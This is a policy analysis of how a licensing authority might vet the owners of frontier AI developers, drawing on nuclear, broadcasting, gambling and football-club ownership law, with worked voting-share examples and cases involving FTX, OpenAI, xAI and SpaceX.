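The cryptocurrency exchange FTX held many licenses before it collapsed in November 2022. Its companies had a registration in the Bahamas, an investment firm license in Cyprus, an exchange registration in Japan, a financial services license in Australia and approval from Dubai's new crypto regulator. In the United States, they held money transmitter licenses in many states, and their subsidiary LedgerX had permission from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to run a derivatives exchange and clearinghouse. FTX had applied for a trust charter in New York but not received one.

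Some of these regimes examined owners. Bahamian law required the people behind a digital asset business to be fit and proper, and European Union rules make supervisors assess the reputation of anyone who buys a large stake in an investment firm. The CFTC had no power to vet the buyer when FTX acquired LedgerX, so the CFTC license isn't an example of a suitability test failing.

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud in 2023 for taking billions of dollars from customers. He had no public record of fraud when FTX obtained its licenses, so he would have passed a test based on a closed list. Under an open standard, he could have offered a good degree, a job at a respected trading firm and well-known investors as references. FTX shows that a determined fraudster can pass several such tests, but not how many dishonest people the tests keep out, because it is a single case chosen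 because it went badly.

Rules on what the companies could do with customers' money worked better. LedgerX and FTX Japan both had to keep customers' assets separate from their own, and they still had those assets after their parent company failed. A developer license could similarly prevent any one person from copying a model on their own, even if the authority has noticed nothing wrong with them.

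### Personality tests and how to fake them

The authority might try to measure character directly when an applicant has no bad record. Some employers use integrity tests, which are questionnaires about attitudes to theft and rule-breaking or about related personality traits. Other questionnaires measure the Dark Tetrad traits that Althaus and Baumann associate with malevolent leaders. In principle, such tests could identify someone like Bankman-Fried before the first known fraud.

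Van Iddekinge and colleagues combined the results of about a hundred studies of integrity tests in 2012. After statistical corrections, test scores had a correlation of 0.32 with misconduct at work, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many of the studies, however, relied on employees to report their own misconduct. When the information came from employers' records or other people, the correlation was only about 0.15. Squaring that figure gives

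0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225,

so the scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in misconduct.

Applicants for control of Company A would also have more reason than most job applicants to fake their answers. A question such as "Have you ever misled a colleague to get your way?" has an obvious right answer. A manipulative buyer would say no, while a scrupulous one might admit to having done it. Test designers add questions that catch people who claim to be impossibly virtuous, but a consultant can coach an applicant to admit to a few harmless faults.

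Asking people who have worked with the applicant would be harder to game. Clinicians who assess psychopathy already combine an interview with records for this reason. The authority could choose which former employees to interview, so that the applicant could not supply only friends, and keep the interviews confidential. Althaus and Baumann hope for tests that nobody can fake, possibly using brain imaging, but researchers have not validated any such test for predicting how executives will behave.

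Levin notes that some broad personality traits seem to correlate with ethical behavior, but that the nature of the decision and the organization around the person also affect it. A questionnaire might therefore help the authority decide where to investigate, but refusing someone because of their answers would be unfair and probably impossible to defend in court.

### Testing 60 people

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when few people are unsuitable. Suppose an authority tests 20 people at each of three developers, 60 in all, and 3 of them are unsuitable. The test detects 60% of unsuitable people and wrongly flags 10% of suitable ones. On average it would flag

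3 × 0.60 = 1.8 unsuitable people

and

57 × 0.10 = 5.7 suitable people.

The share of flags that are correct is

1.8 / (1.8 + 5.7) = 24%.

About three in four people flagged would be suitable, and the test would miss 1.2 unsuitable people. These figures are invented and favor the test. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the figures imply a correlation of about 0.32 between test scores and unsuitability, as high as the more favorable result for integrity tests. With a correlation of 0.15 and the same false alarm rate, the test would detect only about 28% of unsuitable people.

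The authority could respond by setting a stricter cutoff. With the original test, this could reduce the share of suitable people wrongly flagged to 2%, but the test would detect only 30% of unsuitable people. Or the authority could keep the original cutoff and investigate everyone flagged. The last row of the table assumes that the investigation correctly confirms 80% of the flagged people who are unsuitable and wrongly finds 10% of the other flagged people unsuitable.

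| Test | Unsuitable people flagged | Suitable people flagged | Correct flags | Unsuitable people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.8 | 5.7 | 24% | 1.2 |
| Weaker test (correlation 0.15) | 0.8 | 5.7 | 13% | 2.2 |
| Original test, stricter cutoff | 0.9 | 1.1 | 44% | 2.1 |
| Original test, then investigation | 1.4 | 0.6 | 72% | 1.6 |

Investigation makes a large difference, but only if it brings in new evidence. If the first stage flags Company A's founder because of a rumor and the investigators then interview the people who spread it, they can repeat the first stage's mistake.

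The results are less discouraging from the public's point of view. The original test lowers the share of unsuitable people from 5% (3 of 60) to 2.3% (1.2 of the 52.5 who pass). A government that feared a catastrophe might think halving the risk was worth several unjust refusals, particularly of directors, whom a company can replace fairly easily. Wrongly removing a founder with rare technical knowledge would do more harm. A sensible authority would therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and would refuse someone only for specific, proven conduct.

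### Disputed evidence about Sam Altman

Sam Altman would probably be among the first people an American authority tested, and former colleagues have given very different accounts of him. OpenAI's directors dismissed him in November 2023, accusing him of a lack of candor. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a fellow director, had given them a 52-page memo alleging a consistent pattern of lying. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, has said Altman would tell two people opposite things.

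Altman's supporters can point to other evidence. Almost all of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter demanding his return. WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, and also found that the old board had acted in good faith. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so an authority would want the full report.

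Much of this evidence came up again in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now leads a competitor, accused them of "stealing a charity" by turning a nonprofit into a business. He asked the court to remove Altman, undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and award $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Its lawyers offered evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need a for-profit arm, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

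Musk's lawyers tried to persuade the jury that Altman was a liar. When asked whether he was honest, Altman answered "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes. He accepted that people had called him deceptive, but repeatedly said he had not seen the testimony his questioner cited from former colleagues. Officials could disagree about whether these answers were evasive or careful under hostile questioning, depending on how sympathetic they were to him.

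On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. SFist noted that an antitrust question remained open. Musk said that he would appeal and that nobody had ruled on the merits. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attack by a competitor. Musk was right that the merits weren't decided. A finding that he missed a deadline doesn't establish whether Altman was honest, so an authority would be misreading the verdict if it treated it as proof for either side.

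A licensing authority might have to decide a question the court left undecided. It could borrow a procedure from broadcasting law. Under the U.S. Code, any "party in interest" can petition the FCC to deny a license, but the petition must allege specific facts and include sworn statements from people with personal knowledge. The applicant can reply. If an AI law copied this procedure, Musk's company might file a petition against OpenAI, and Murati could swear to what Altman had told her. Sutskever's memo would be weaker evidence, because he said in a deposition that most of its screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

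Whether Altman passed would depend heavily on the design of the test. A test limited to a closed list of convictions and official findings would turn up nothing against him. He would probably also pass under the FCC's 1986 policy, since no court or agency has found that he lied to the government. Under the NRC's approach, officials could consider how candid he had been with his own directors, because a chief executive who misled a board about safety might also mislead a regulator. Nevada's standard would be the hardest for him to meet, because he would have to prove his honesty against the word of former colleagues.

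The public record seems too thin to justify refusing him a license, but it does give an authority reason to interview Murati, Sutskever and the former directors under oath. Nevada protects such witnesses from defamation claims over relevant sworn testimony in its official proceedings, according to the Nevada Revised Statutes. That protection would help a former employee who feared a lawsuit, but it would also make a false accusation less risky for a competitor.

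Musk would have to take the same test because he controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Engadget described him as combative on the witness stand and said he missed the closing arguments, although the judge had ordered him to remain available to testify again. Under an open standard, officials could treat his absence as a sign that he disregards lawful orders or dismiss it as a minor lapse.

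## What happens when control of a licensed developer is sold?

A suitability test would give little protection if a founder who had passed it could sell the company to someone who would have failed. Nuclear and broadcasting law prevent this by requiring the regulator to approve a change of control before it takes effect. Congress could copy this rule for AI with few changes, and it would suit an ordinary sale of shares. But it might not cover a deal in which another company obtains a frontier developer's model weights and researchers, often what a buyer wants most, without buying any shares.

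### Prior approval in nuclear power and broadcasting

Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids anyone to transfer a nuclear license "voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly" without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An involuntary transfer might follow a bankruptcy or an owner's death. In a direct transfer, the plant gets a new owner, who becomes the licensee. In an indirect transfer, the licensee stays the same but somebody new controls it, usually because of a merger at a parent company. Indirect transfers are more common, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers*, which counted more than 115 applications between 1999 and January 2020.

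Under the US nuclear rule *Transfer of licenses* (eCFR), the buyer must provide much the same information about its identity, finances and technical ability as a first-time applicant, and must state the purpose of the transfer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves the transfer if the buyer is qualified and the transfer is otherwise lawful.

Section 310(d) of the Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, covers the same kinds of transfer. The FCC must find that the sale serves the public interest, and it must judge the buyer as if the buyer were applying for the license under section 308, which includes the character clause. It may not consider whether someone else would make a better owner. Pillsbury, a law firm that represents broadcasters, writes in *Articles Posted in Transactions* that the FCC looks at actual as well as legal control, and at negative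 as well as affirmative control, when deciding whether control has changed. Negative control is the power to block decisions, which a shareholder with exactly half the votes has.

The broadcasting rule is the better model for a suitability test. A staff instruction at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a transfer review as mostly checks on finances, decommissioning funds, foreign control, insurance and technical qualifications. Character is not on that list, although the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC ask about it. If an AI statute required consent to a sale without saying what the authority must examine, officials could check little beyond the buyer's finances.

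### Closing without consent

The FCC warns companies that completing a deal without its approval may lead to enforcement, but the penalties are often small. An Oregon radio licensee paid $16,000 after control passed among a mother, her daughter and sisters. Pillsbury (2025) reported that another company paid $100,000 after buying businesses that held radio licenses. Fines of this size would matter little to someone paying billions of dollars for Company A. In another case, FCC staff discovered unauthorized transfers at four stations only when they processed the licensee's later applications (FCC, 2025).

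Losing the license is a much greater threat. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026) describes the case of three Texas radio stations whose owner applied in 2023 to transfer them to her cousin, a Mexican citizen. FCC staff suspected that the cousin already controlled them. In November 2021, the cousin paid $1,987,500 for the right to collect a $2.45 million debt from the stations' parent company. Later that month, the owner bought the parent company for $10,000. A company that the cousin owned with her sisters supplied the stations' programs, sold all their advertising and for a time employed the owner as its finance chief. Staff sent the case to a judge to decide whether the parties had concealed a transfer and whether they had the character to hold a license. The parties withdrew their application and declined a hearing, which left the FCC's commissioners to decide whether to revoke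 the licenses.

Enforcement can also take too long. In 2000 Autoliv, a Stockholm company, acquired a small research reactor in California by buying the companies that owned it. US law bars foreign companies from owning such a reactor, and Autoliv didn't ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for consent. According to the NRC's *Order Prohibiting Operation of Aerotest Radiography and Research Reactor* (2013), the agency told Autoliv in 2003 to plan a sale or give up control. It approved a buyer in 2010, but the sale fell through and the reactor stopped routine operation that October. The NRC didn't formally prohibit operation until July 2013.

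So the reactor ran for a decade under an owner who could not lawfully own it. The reactor stayed in one place, but a new owner of Company A could copy its weights within hours. An AI statute should therefore attach automatic consequences to an unapproved purchase: the buyer's votes don't count, the buyer loses all access to models, and an independent trustee takes the shares and sells them. The authority would need to prove only that the buyer had skipped approval, which is easier than proving bad character.

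### A sale of Company A, step by step

Suppose the founder agrees to sell all 100 million supervoting shares to one buyer, and the charter lets the shares keep their extra votes. The buyer would have 52.6% of the votes. The contract would make the sale conditional on approval, and the founder and buyer would file a joint application. The application should name the buyer's backers, the source of the money and any planned changes to the safety staff. It should also disclose debts, service contracts and family ties between the parties, since these made the FCC suspicious in Texas.

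The authority would then publish the application. U.S. law requires the FCC to wait at least 30 days after public notice before approving a substantial change of broadcast ownership. An AI authority could use a similar period to collect sworn statements from people who have worked with the buyer.

Vetting needs a deadline, because during a long wait an owner who wants to leave may neglect the company and key staff may quit. The Texas application was almost three years old by the time of Pillsbury's report, partly because the applicants kept changing their answers. If the authority misses its deadline and silence counts as consent, a buyer benefits from overwhelming officials with documents, but if silence counts as refusal, officials can block a sale without giving a reason. Letting a court order a prompt decision while the founder keeps the votes would avoid both problems.

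Until the authority decides, the buyer should have no vote, no board seat and no access to weights or unreleased models. Buyers normally inspect a company before paying for it, so an independent expert could test the models and report on their performance without giving the buyer the models. Purchase contracts tend to restrict what the seller may do before closing. The founder could reasonably promise not to issue new shares, but a promise to consult the buyer before changing the safety budget would give the buyer influence that the authority had not approved.

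The authority would decide whether the proposed buyer meets the standard. The FCC's rule against comparing the proposed buyer with other possible owners is worth copying. Without it, officials could refuse an honest buyer because they hoped for a richer one, or one they liked better.

A regulator can approve a sale with conditions. When AmerGen, a company half owned by British Energy, took over Three Mile Island Unit 1 in 1999, the NRC required that the American half-owner keep control of safety decisions and that US citizens make them. If an overseas buyer took half of Company A, a similar condition could keep that buyer out of decisions about security and model releases.

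In 2017, the NRC approved the sale of the California reactor to a buyer it had rejected four years earlier for lack of money. The order, published in the Federal Register as *In the Matter of Aerotest Operations, Inc* (2017), required the seller, Autoliv, to provide about $8.3 million, plus interest, for purposes that included a year's running costs and eventual decommissioning. The approval would lapse if the sale did not close within a year. The seller of Company A could similarly pay in advance for a year of security and monitoring. A statute should limit the conditions on a sale to safety and security, because officials could otherwise use them to extract political favors.

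### The founder sells half

The founder might instead sell only 50 million of the supervoting shares. Founder and buyer would each own 5% of Company A's equity, but their votes would depend on the charter. If the sold shares keep ten votes each, the total stays at 1,900 million, and founder and buyer each have

500 / 1,900 = 26.3%.

If the sold shares convert to one vote each, as supervoting shares normally do when someone sells them at Alphabet or Meta, the total falls to 500 + 50 + 900 = 1,450 million. The founder then has

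500 / 1,450 = 34.5%

and the buyer has

50 / 1,450 = 3.4%.

| Who must apply for vetting? | Buyer if the shares keep ten votes | Buyer if the shares convert to one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with more than 10% of the equity | No (5%) | No (5%) |
| Anyone with more than 10% of the votes | Yes (26.3%) | No (3.4%) |
| Anyone with more than 25% of the votes | Yes (26.3%) | No (3.4%) |
| Anyone with more than 50% of the votes | No | No |
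| Anyone with more than 10% of a voting class (Nevada) | Yes (50% of the supervoting shares) | No (5.3% of the ordinary shares) |

Conversion leaves an authority with much less to do, since a buyer with 3.4% of the votes has little power to abuse. The founder loses the majority but remains the largest voter. If every shareholder votes, the founder is outvoted only when more than 76% of the other votes are cast against the founder. But shareholders can amend a charter, and a founder with 52.6% of the votes could probably remove the conversion rule shortly before selling. A license should therefore treat that amendment as a change needing approval.

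If the shares keep their votes, a 25% threshold is easy to avoid. A buyer who took 47 million shares instead of 50 million would have 470 million of the 1,900 million votes, or 24.7%. A 50% threshold is even weaker, because the founder and buyer could agree to vote together and control the company with 52.6% of the votes without either of them individually needing vetting.

Amazon's and Google's nonvoting shares in Anthropic gain votes when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. An authority should therefore count the votes a buyer will have after the sale, not the votes the seller had.

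The *Critical Defense Ownership Review Act* (2026), a House bill before the U.S. Congress, would require a Defense Department review before an investment company acquired 25% of the equity in a major defense supplier, or control of it. The bill defines control as the power to decide important matters, even if the holder never uses it. A "major defense supplier" includes any company with technology "potentially significant to defense capabilities", which would presumably cover frontier developers. The department would examine security, competition and finances, but not the buyer's honesty, and the bill does not expressly let it refuse a purchase. A rival developer that wasn't an investment company would not need the review.

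### Weights, teams, allies and lenders

A licensed developer could sell a copy of its best model's weights to another company without any change in its own shareholders. The model would then have a second owner whom nobody had vetted. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act would require a new statement when ownership of a frontier model passes to someone else, but a contract that only allowed the other company to use the weights might not trigger that requirement. Contracts can also give another company access to development methods. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until 2030, or until artificial general intelligence if that came first, according to Fortune. A developer license could require consent before anyone outside the company receives weights or such methods, whatever the contract calls the arrangement.

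Computing assets need a separate rule. If Company A sold its data center to an investor and rented it back, the investor would control the building and the hardware that runs the models. A license for large computing clusters, attached to the facility, would subject that investor to the authority's review.

Hiring a company's core team is harder to regulate than buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a license to its technology. Inflection's shareholders still owned the company. Britain's competition authority later ruled that the arrangement amounted to a merger it could review, and cleared it. An AI authority could adopt the same reasoning, but requiring researchers to get approval before changing jobs would seriously burden them. Putting the duty on the company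 that hires them would be fairer. That company needs its own developer license to train frontier models, so the authority will either have vetted its owners already or can vet them when it applies.

Allied investors can buy shares gradually and each stay below the threshold. Three funds that each acquired 170 million of Company A's ordinary shares would have 8.9% of the votes apiece and 26.8% together, slightly more than the buyer of half the founder's shares. A rule that adds up their holdings works only if the authority can show that they act together, and their agreement may be unwritten. A gradual change is easier to detect in the company's own records. Barrett Media's *Max Media To Pay $15,000 Penalty Under FCC Consent Decree* describes ownership changes at a broadcaster since 2009, including investors leaving and shares passing to earlier shareholders. Together, these changes amounted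 to a transfer of control that the FCC had never approved. An AI authority could likewise compare the current owners with those it last approved, instead of judging each transaction separately.

Lenders are a simpler problem because the authority can deal with them in advance. If Company A's founder borrowed against 60 million supervoting shares and defaulted, the lender could seize the shares. At ten votes each, they would give the lender 31.6% of the votes and leave the founder with 21.1%. Section 184 lets the NRC consent to a mortgage on a nuclear plant when the owner takes out the loan, with the lender's later rights subject to the NRC's rules. An AI license could let founders pledge shares on the condition that a lender who seizes them cannot vote them and must sell them to an approved buyer.

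### When the government licenses only the model

If regulators licensed only models, someone who bought Company A would get the licensed model, all the unreleased models, the computers and the staff. The model license would probably remain valid, because the model had not changed. Similarly, under US drug regulation, a company can sell an approved drug application to another company, and the two only have to notify the Food and Drug Administration. The buyer of Company A would need a new model license for the next release, but could use everything inside the company immediately.

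Lawmakers could require a model's license to end or be renewed when control of its developer is sold. Customers could then lose a safe product because of a dispute about the new owner, and that owner could still use the developer's unreleased models.

Neither type of license can recall weights that a developer has already published. Export controls generally can't either, because they don't usually cover published software, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The authority can still regulate what Company A does next, such as training a stronger version or running the model for customers. Vetting a buyer of Company A would therefore protect its future models but not the published one. In this respect, publishing weights is more final than selling the company, and it deserves at least as much scrutiny beforehand.

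### Musk's bid for OpenAI

On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Altman rejected the unsolicited offer the same day (Clark and Metz, 2025, *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*). The board unanimously rejected it four days later (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*).

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Board Rejects $97.4 Billion Musk Bid to Take Company* (2025) describes a cash offer for the nonprofit's assets. A prior-approval rule would not have applied, because the board refused the bid. If the board had accepted, the rule's wording would have determined whether it covered the deal. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so a rule that counted only share purchases would have missed the deal, while a rule based on the power to appoint directors would have covered it.

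The authority would then have had to vet Musk and find out what rights his allies would receive. A rule like section 310(d) would have barred it from considering whether OpenAI was better off under its existing board. It could still have treated Musk's control of a competing developer as a competition concern, but not as evidence about his honesty.

### The conditions on OpenAI's recapitalization

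OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025 went through something close to prior approval. The company had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware, Kathy Jennings, and California, Rob Bonta, prompted it to, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Jennings announced on October 28 that she did not object. Her review had taken more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the agreement between Bonta's office and OpenAI.

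The terms Delaware announced included several protections for the nonprofit's oversight, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit would keep its power over the company's board, and its safety and security committee could review the development of OpenAI's technology and stop a release. Within a year, the nonprofit would also need at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano appear to meet that requirement.

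These terms govern how OpenAI shares power rather than who holds it. A critic named Weissman told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. His objection points to a limit of such conditions, since the attorneys general could secure a committee's power to stop a release but couldn't make its members willing to use it. Vetting the members would help only a little, since an honest person may still defer to a popular chief executive.

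The attorneys general had this influence because OpenAI's parent is a charity and state officials supervise charities. They would have had no such role in a sale of Company A, an ordinary business. But their review is evidence that officials can examine a change in control of a frontier developer for more than a year, and substantially alter it, while the developer keeps operating.

### xAI's merger into SpaceX

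SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, when Musk controlled both companies. The merger would not have needed approval under a rule that applied only when a new person gained control. It probably would have needed approval under the rule used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which treats a change of parent company as an indirect transfer of the license even if the licensee itself stays the same.

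The NRC's approach is better here. Although Musk remained in charge, xAI became part of a company with its own directors, executives, investors and debts, some of which could affect how xAI trained and secured its models. But a full review would have wasted time on a controlling owner the authority would already have vetted. The broadcasting statute waives the 30-day wait for transfers that do not substantially change ownership or control, and an AI authority could offer a similar short procedure. Musk would not have had to take the test again, but any SpaceX director or executive would have had to pass it before gaining authority over xAI's models.

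## What happens when an owner dies, or proves unsuitable after approval?

An authority can delay a sale until it has vetted the buyer, but when a founder dies, control may pass to an heir it hasn't vetted. The authority may also discover years later that somebody it approved is dishonest. In both cases, an unsuitable person may already have control when officials first act. The law has to settle who votes the shares in the meantime, and how to remove an owner without shutting down a service that many people use.

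### Death and incapacity in broadcasting and gambling law

CustomsMobile's *Application for involuntary assignment of license or transfer of control* gives the current text of 47 CFR 73.3541, the US broadcasting rule on involuntary transfers. The FCC must receive prompt written notice when a licensee, or anyone who directly or indirectly controls a company that holds a license, dies or becomes legally disabled. Within 30 days, someone must apply for consent to transfer control to whoever may succeed under the law governing the estate. That is usually the executor, who manages a dead person's property until the heirs receive it. If the executor later passes a controlling stake to an heir, that second change of control also needs consent.

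Nevada is stricter about the interim. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 9, Closing of Business; Death or Disability; Insolvency* (2025) bars a dead owner's relatives and executors from helping to run the casino or taking money from it until they have permission.

| | Broadcasting | Nevada gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives notice | Not specified | A relative or representative, the person in charge of the business, or the company |
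| When | Promptly | Immediately |
| Deadline to apply | 30 days after the death or legal disability | 90 days after the death, or after the court order if the transfer needs one; the chair of the state's Gaming Control Board can extend this |
| Who may take part meanwhile | Not specified | Nobody from the family or estate without a license, a temporary license or the chair's approval |
| How heirs qualify | FCC consent | Interim permission first, then an application to transfer the shares |

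For a frontier developer, Nevada's freeze is the better starting point, but it has two gaps. If the heirs need a court order, the 90 days begin only when the court issues it, so a family dispute over the will could delay vetting for a year or more. The rule also mentions only operating the business and receiving its proceeds, not voting, even though an heir to Company A could do more harm by electing a new board than by collecting dividends.

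Incapacity is harder to date than death. The broadcasting rule refers to "legal disability" and Nevada's to a disability that a court has established. If Company A's founder fell into a coma, weeks might pass before a court appointed a guardian, and until then anyone with a power of attorney might vote the founder's shares. A license could require the founder to name a stand-in, whom the authority would vet in advance so that approval still came before control. The stand-in would take over the votes when the founder died or two independent doctors certified incapacity, and would give them up when an approved heir was ready or the founder recovered.

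### Company A's three heirs

Suppose the founder dies and leaves the 100 million supervoting shares equally to three children. Until the estate is settled, the executor controls all of those shares, which carry 52.6% of the votes. The executor could be a family lawyer with no interest in AI, and would have enough votes to replace Company A's board. The authority should therefore vet the executor or give the votes to the stand-in.

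Each child then receives 33.3 million shares. If these keep ten votes each, every heir has

333.3 / 1,900 = 17.5%

of the votes. If the shares convert to one vote each, the company's total falls to 1,000 million votes and every heir has

33.3 / 1,000 = 3.3%.

| | Shares keep ten votes | Shares convert to one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Each heir's votes | 17.5% | 3.3% |
| The three heirs' votes together | 52.6% | 10% |
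| Does a test above 10% of the votes cover them? | Yes, each heir | No |
| Does a test above 25% of the votes cover them? | Only as a group | No |
| Does Nevada's test above 10% of a voting class cover them? | Yes, each has a third of the supervoting class | No |

A 25% threshold would thus let three people inherit control of Company A without any of them being tested. Officials could try to prove that the heirs act together, but siblings seldom sign voting agreements and may not know how they will vote. It would be simpler to presume that people who inherit from the same owner are a group, and to test each of them. An heir who objected could avoid the test by converting their shares to shares with one vote each. If an heir were a child, the authority would test the guardian who votes on the child's behalf.

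The authority might approve two heirs and refuse the third. If the third heir had to sell and those shares then converted to one vote, the total would fall to 1,600 million votes, and the other two would have

666.7 / 1,600 = 41.7%.

The family would lose its majority because of one member's record. That may be good for the public, but the authority should work out the effect on control beforehand, since the overseas investor's 200 million votes would become more valuable to either side in a dispute.

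### Succession at SpaceX and other developers

The heirs of Elon Musk, xAI's controlling owner, could apparently keep his supervoting shares with their extra votes. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company went public, summarizes its charter. Class B shares carry ten votes each and convert to shares with one vote when they change hands, including involuntarily or by operation of law. But the exceptions include transfers to family members and certain trusts, and some transfers for estate or succession planning. If an exception applied, Musk's heirs would be in the position of Company A's three children, and their shares would still carry ten votes each.

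Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes in May 2026, largely through trusts. One revocable trust, with Musk as its trustee, held about two-thirds of the Class B shares that the filing attributes to him. When a trustee dies, a successor normally takes over and the trust remains the registered holder. An authority that watched only the share register would miss the change, so the law should treat a new trustee as a new controlling owner.

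Conversion might not disperse control at SpaceX. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B shares exist. Musk had about 5,219 million of the 5,603 million Class B shares, excluding his unexercised options. If all his Class B shares converted, the holders of the remaining 384 million, about 3% of the company's shares at the time, would apparently elect most of the board.

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) urged SpaceX to have a single class of voting stock, or at least to end the extra votes on some shares within a limited period. An expiry date would limit how long heirs could hold inherited control, but it would not stop them from inheriting control if the founder died the year after the company went public. A license could cover that case by requiring the founder's shares to convert to ordinary voting stock at death.

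Inheritance matters much less at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody inherits a seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board. At Anthropic, one founder's death would leave the other six in charge of Founder LLC, although the authority would need to know whether an heir took over the dead founder's vote.

### Owners already in control when the law begins

None of the people who now control frontier developers has passed a suitability test. A statute could exempt them permanently to avoid disrupting companies built under the old rules. But Musk and Mark Zuckerberg would then never have to take the test, while anyone who bought their shares would. Because there are so few frontier developers, the test would also apply to almost nobody for years.

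England's Independent Football Regulator may test a sitting club owner's suitability only if it has information that gives it grounds for concern. The Football Governance Act 2025 created the regulator after a series of financial crises at clubs, and the regime has applied to sitting owners since December 12, 2025. According to Mondaq's *Football Club Owners Take Heed*, an owner is anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, a right to appoint or remove an officer, or significant influence or control, even through a trust. Owners and clubs must report changes in their circumstances that could affect the owner's suitability. Since May 5, 2026, new owners have needed approval before becoming owners. The regulator has 90 days to decide, or up to 150 in complex cases, according to Mondaq's *The Football Governance Act 2025*.

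The Act also makes it harder to remove an existing owner than to refuse a new one. The regulator must refuse a prospective owner if it has grounds to suspect that any of the person's wealth is connected to serious crime. It can remove an existing owner on that ground only if, after reasonable inquiries, it finds the connection more likely than not. The difference is fair to owners, because removal takes away property they already have and refusal only denies a buyer an opportunity. But the higher threshold for removal protects the public less well, because a criminal who already owns a club can do at least as much damage as one who wants to buy it.

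Some of the cases the regulator has published so far were easy. In November 2026 it approved two American investors, Tim Leiweke and Francesca Bodie, as owners of Bolton Wanderers, finding that they had "the requisite honesty and integrity" and enough money. Gallagher (2026) reports in *Regulator clears Leiweke and Bodie’s Bolton investment* that their firm had already put several million pounds into the club by August.

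Manchester City may be a much harder case. An independent commission found that the club had broken the Premier League's financial rules 114 times. The club denies wrongdoing and has appealed. David Kogan, the regulator's chair, says in The Straits Times' *Football regulator has ‘absolute power’ to force Man City owners to sell* that he will wait for the appeal before deciding whether to investigate the owners. Waiting makes sense when the evidence may change and the alleged breaches concern accounts. It would be riskier if Company A's founder were appealing a finding that they had lied about a dangerous model, because the founder would still have access to the model during the appeal.

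A regulator that tests owners only when there is cause for concern also depends on someone reporting that concern. Niall Couper of Fair Game, a group that campaigned for the football regulator, argued in March 2026 for "looking under the bonnet" of existing clubs because earlier ownership rules had been too weak. His argument applies more strongly to AI developers, whose owners have never faced an ownership test.

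Delayed testing would suit this industry better. The football regulator oversees more than a hundred clubs, but an AI authority might have only 60 people to assess at three developers. At five assessments a month, it would finish in a year. It could start with the people who have the most votes or can order a training run, and let everyone keep working until their turn unless it had evidence of an immediate danger. After that, it would need to retest people who stayed in place only for cause.

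### Remedies against an unsuitable owner

The authority's options differ in how much they burden the owner and everyone else. The table covers a case in which Company A's founder is alive, holds 52.6% of the votes and has failed the test.

| Remedy | What happens at Company A | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the founder's votes | Only the other 900 million votes count | The overseas investor's share of those votes is 22.2%, up from 10.5% |
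| Appoint an independent trustee | The trustee casts the founder's votes | The trustee now controls the company and needs vetting |
| Convert the shares to one vote each | The founder keeps 10% of the equity and has 10% of the votes | The founder may still have allies on the board |
| Require a sale | The founder receives the price and leaves | Someone suitable must buy |
| Revoke the license | Company A stops frontier work | Users, staff and other shareholders suffer too |

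Conversion deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it removes the founder's control without taking the founder's wealth, and it needs no buyer. It could also be part of a required sale. If the founder's shares converted and a broker sold them to thousands of small investors, the authority would have no new controlling owner to vet.

The football regulator has most of these powers over owners, though it can't convert shares. Once it finds an owner unsuitable, it must normally direct that person to take all reasonable steps to leave. It can also forbid the owner to vote, hire or dismiss staff, or change the club's corporate structure. If that leaves a gap in management, it can appoint a temporary officer at the club's expense. If a sitting owner disobeys without a reasonable excuse, the regulator can order the owner's removal and appoint trustees to carry it out. The trustees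 need relevant skills and no conflict of interest, and they must get the regulator's approval before arranging a sale. Alastair Campbell, a podcast host, asked Kogan whether an owner could refuse to go, and Kogan answered that the regulator had "absolute power" to insist.

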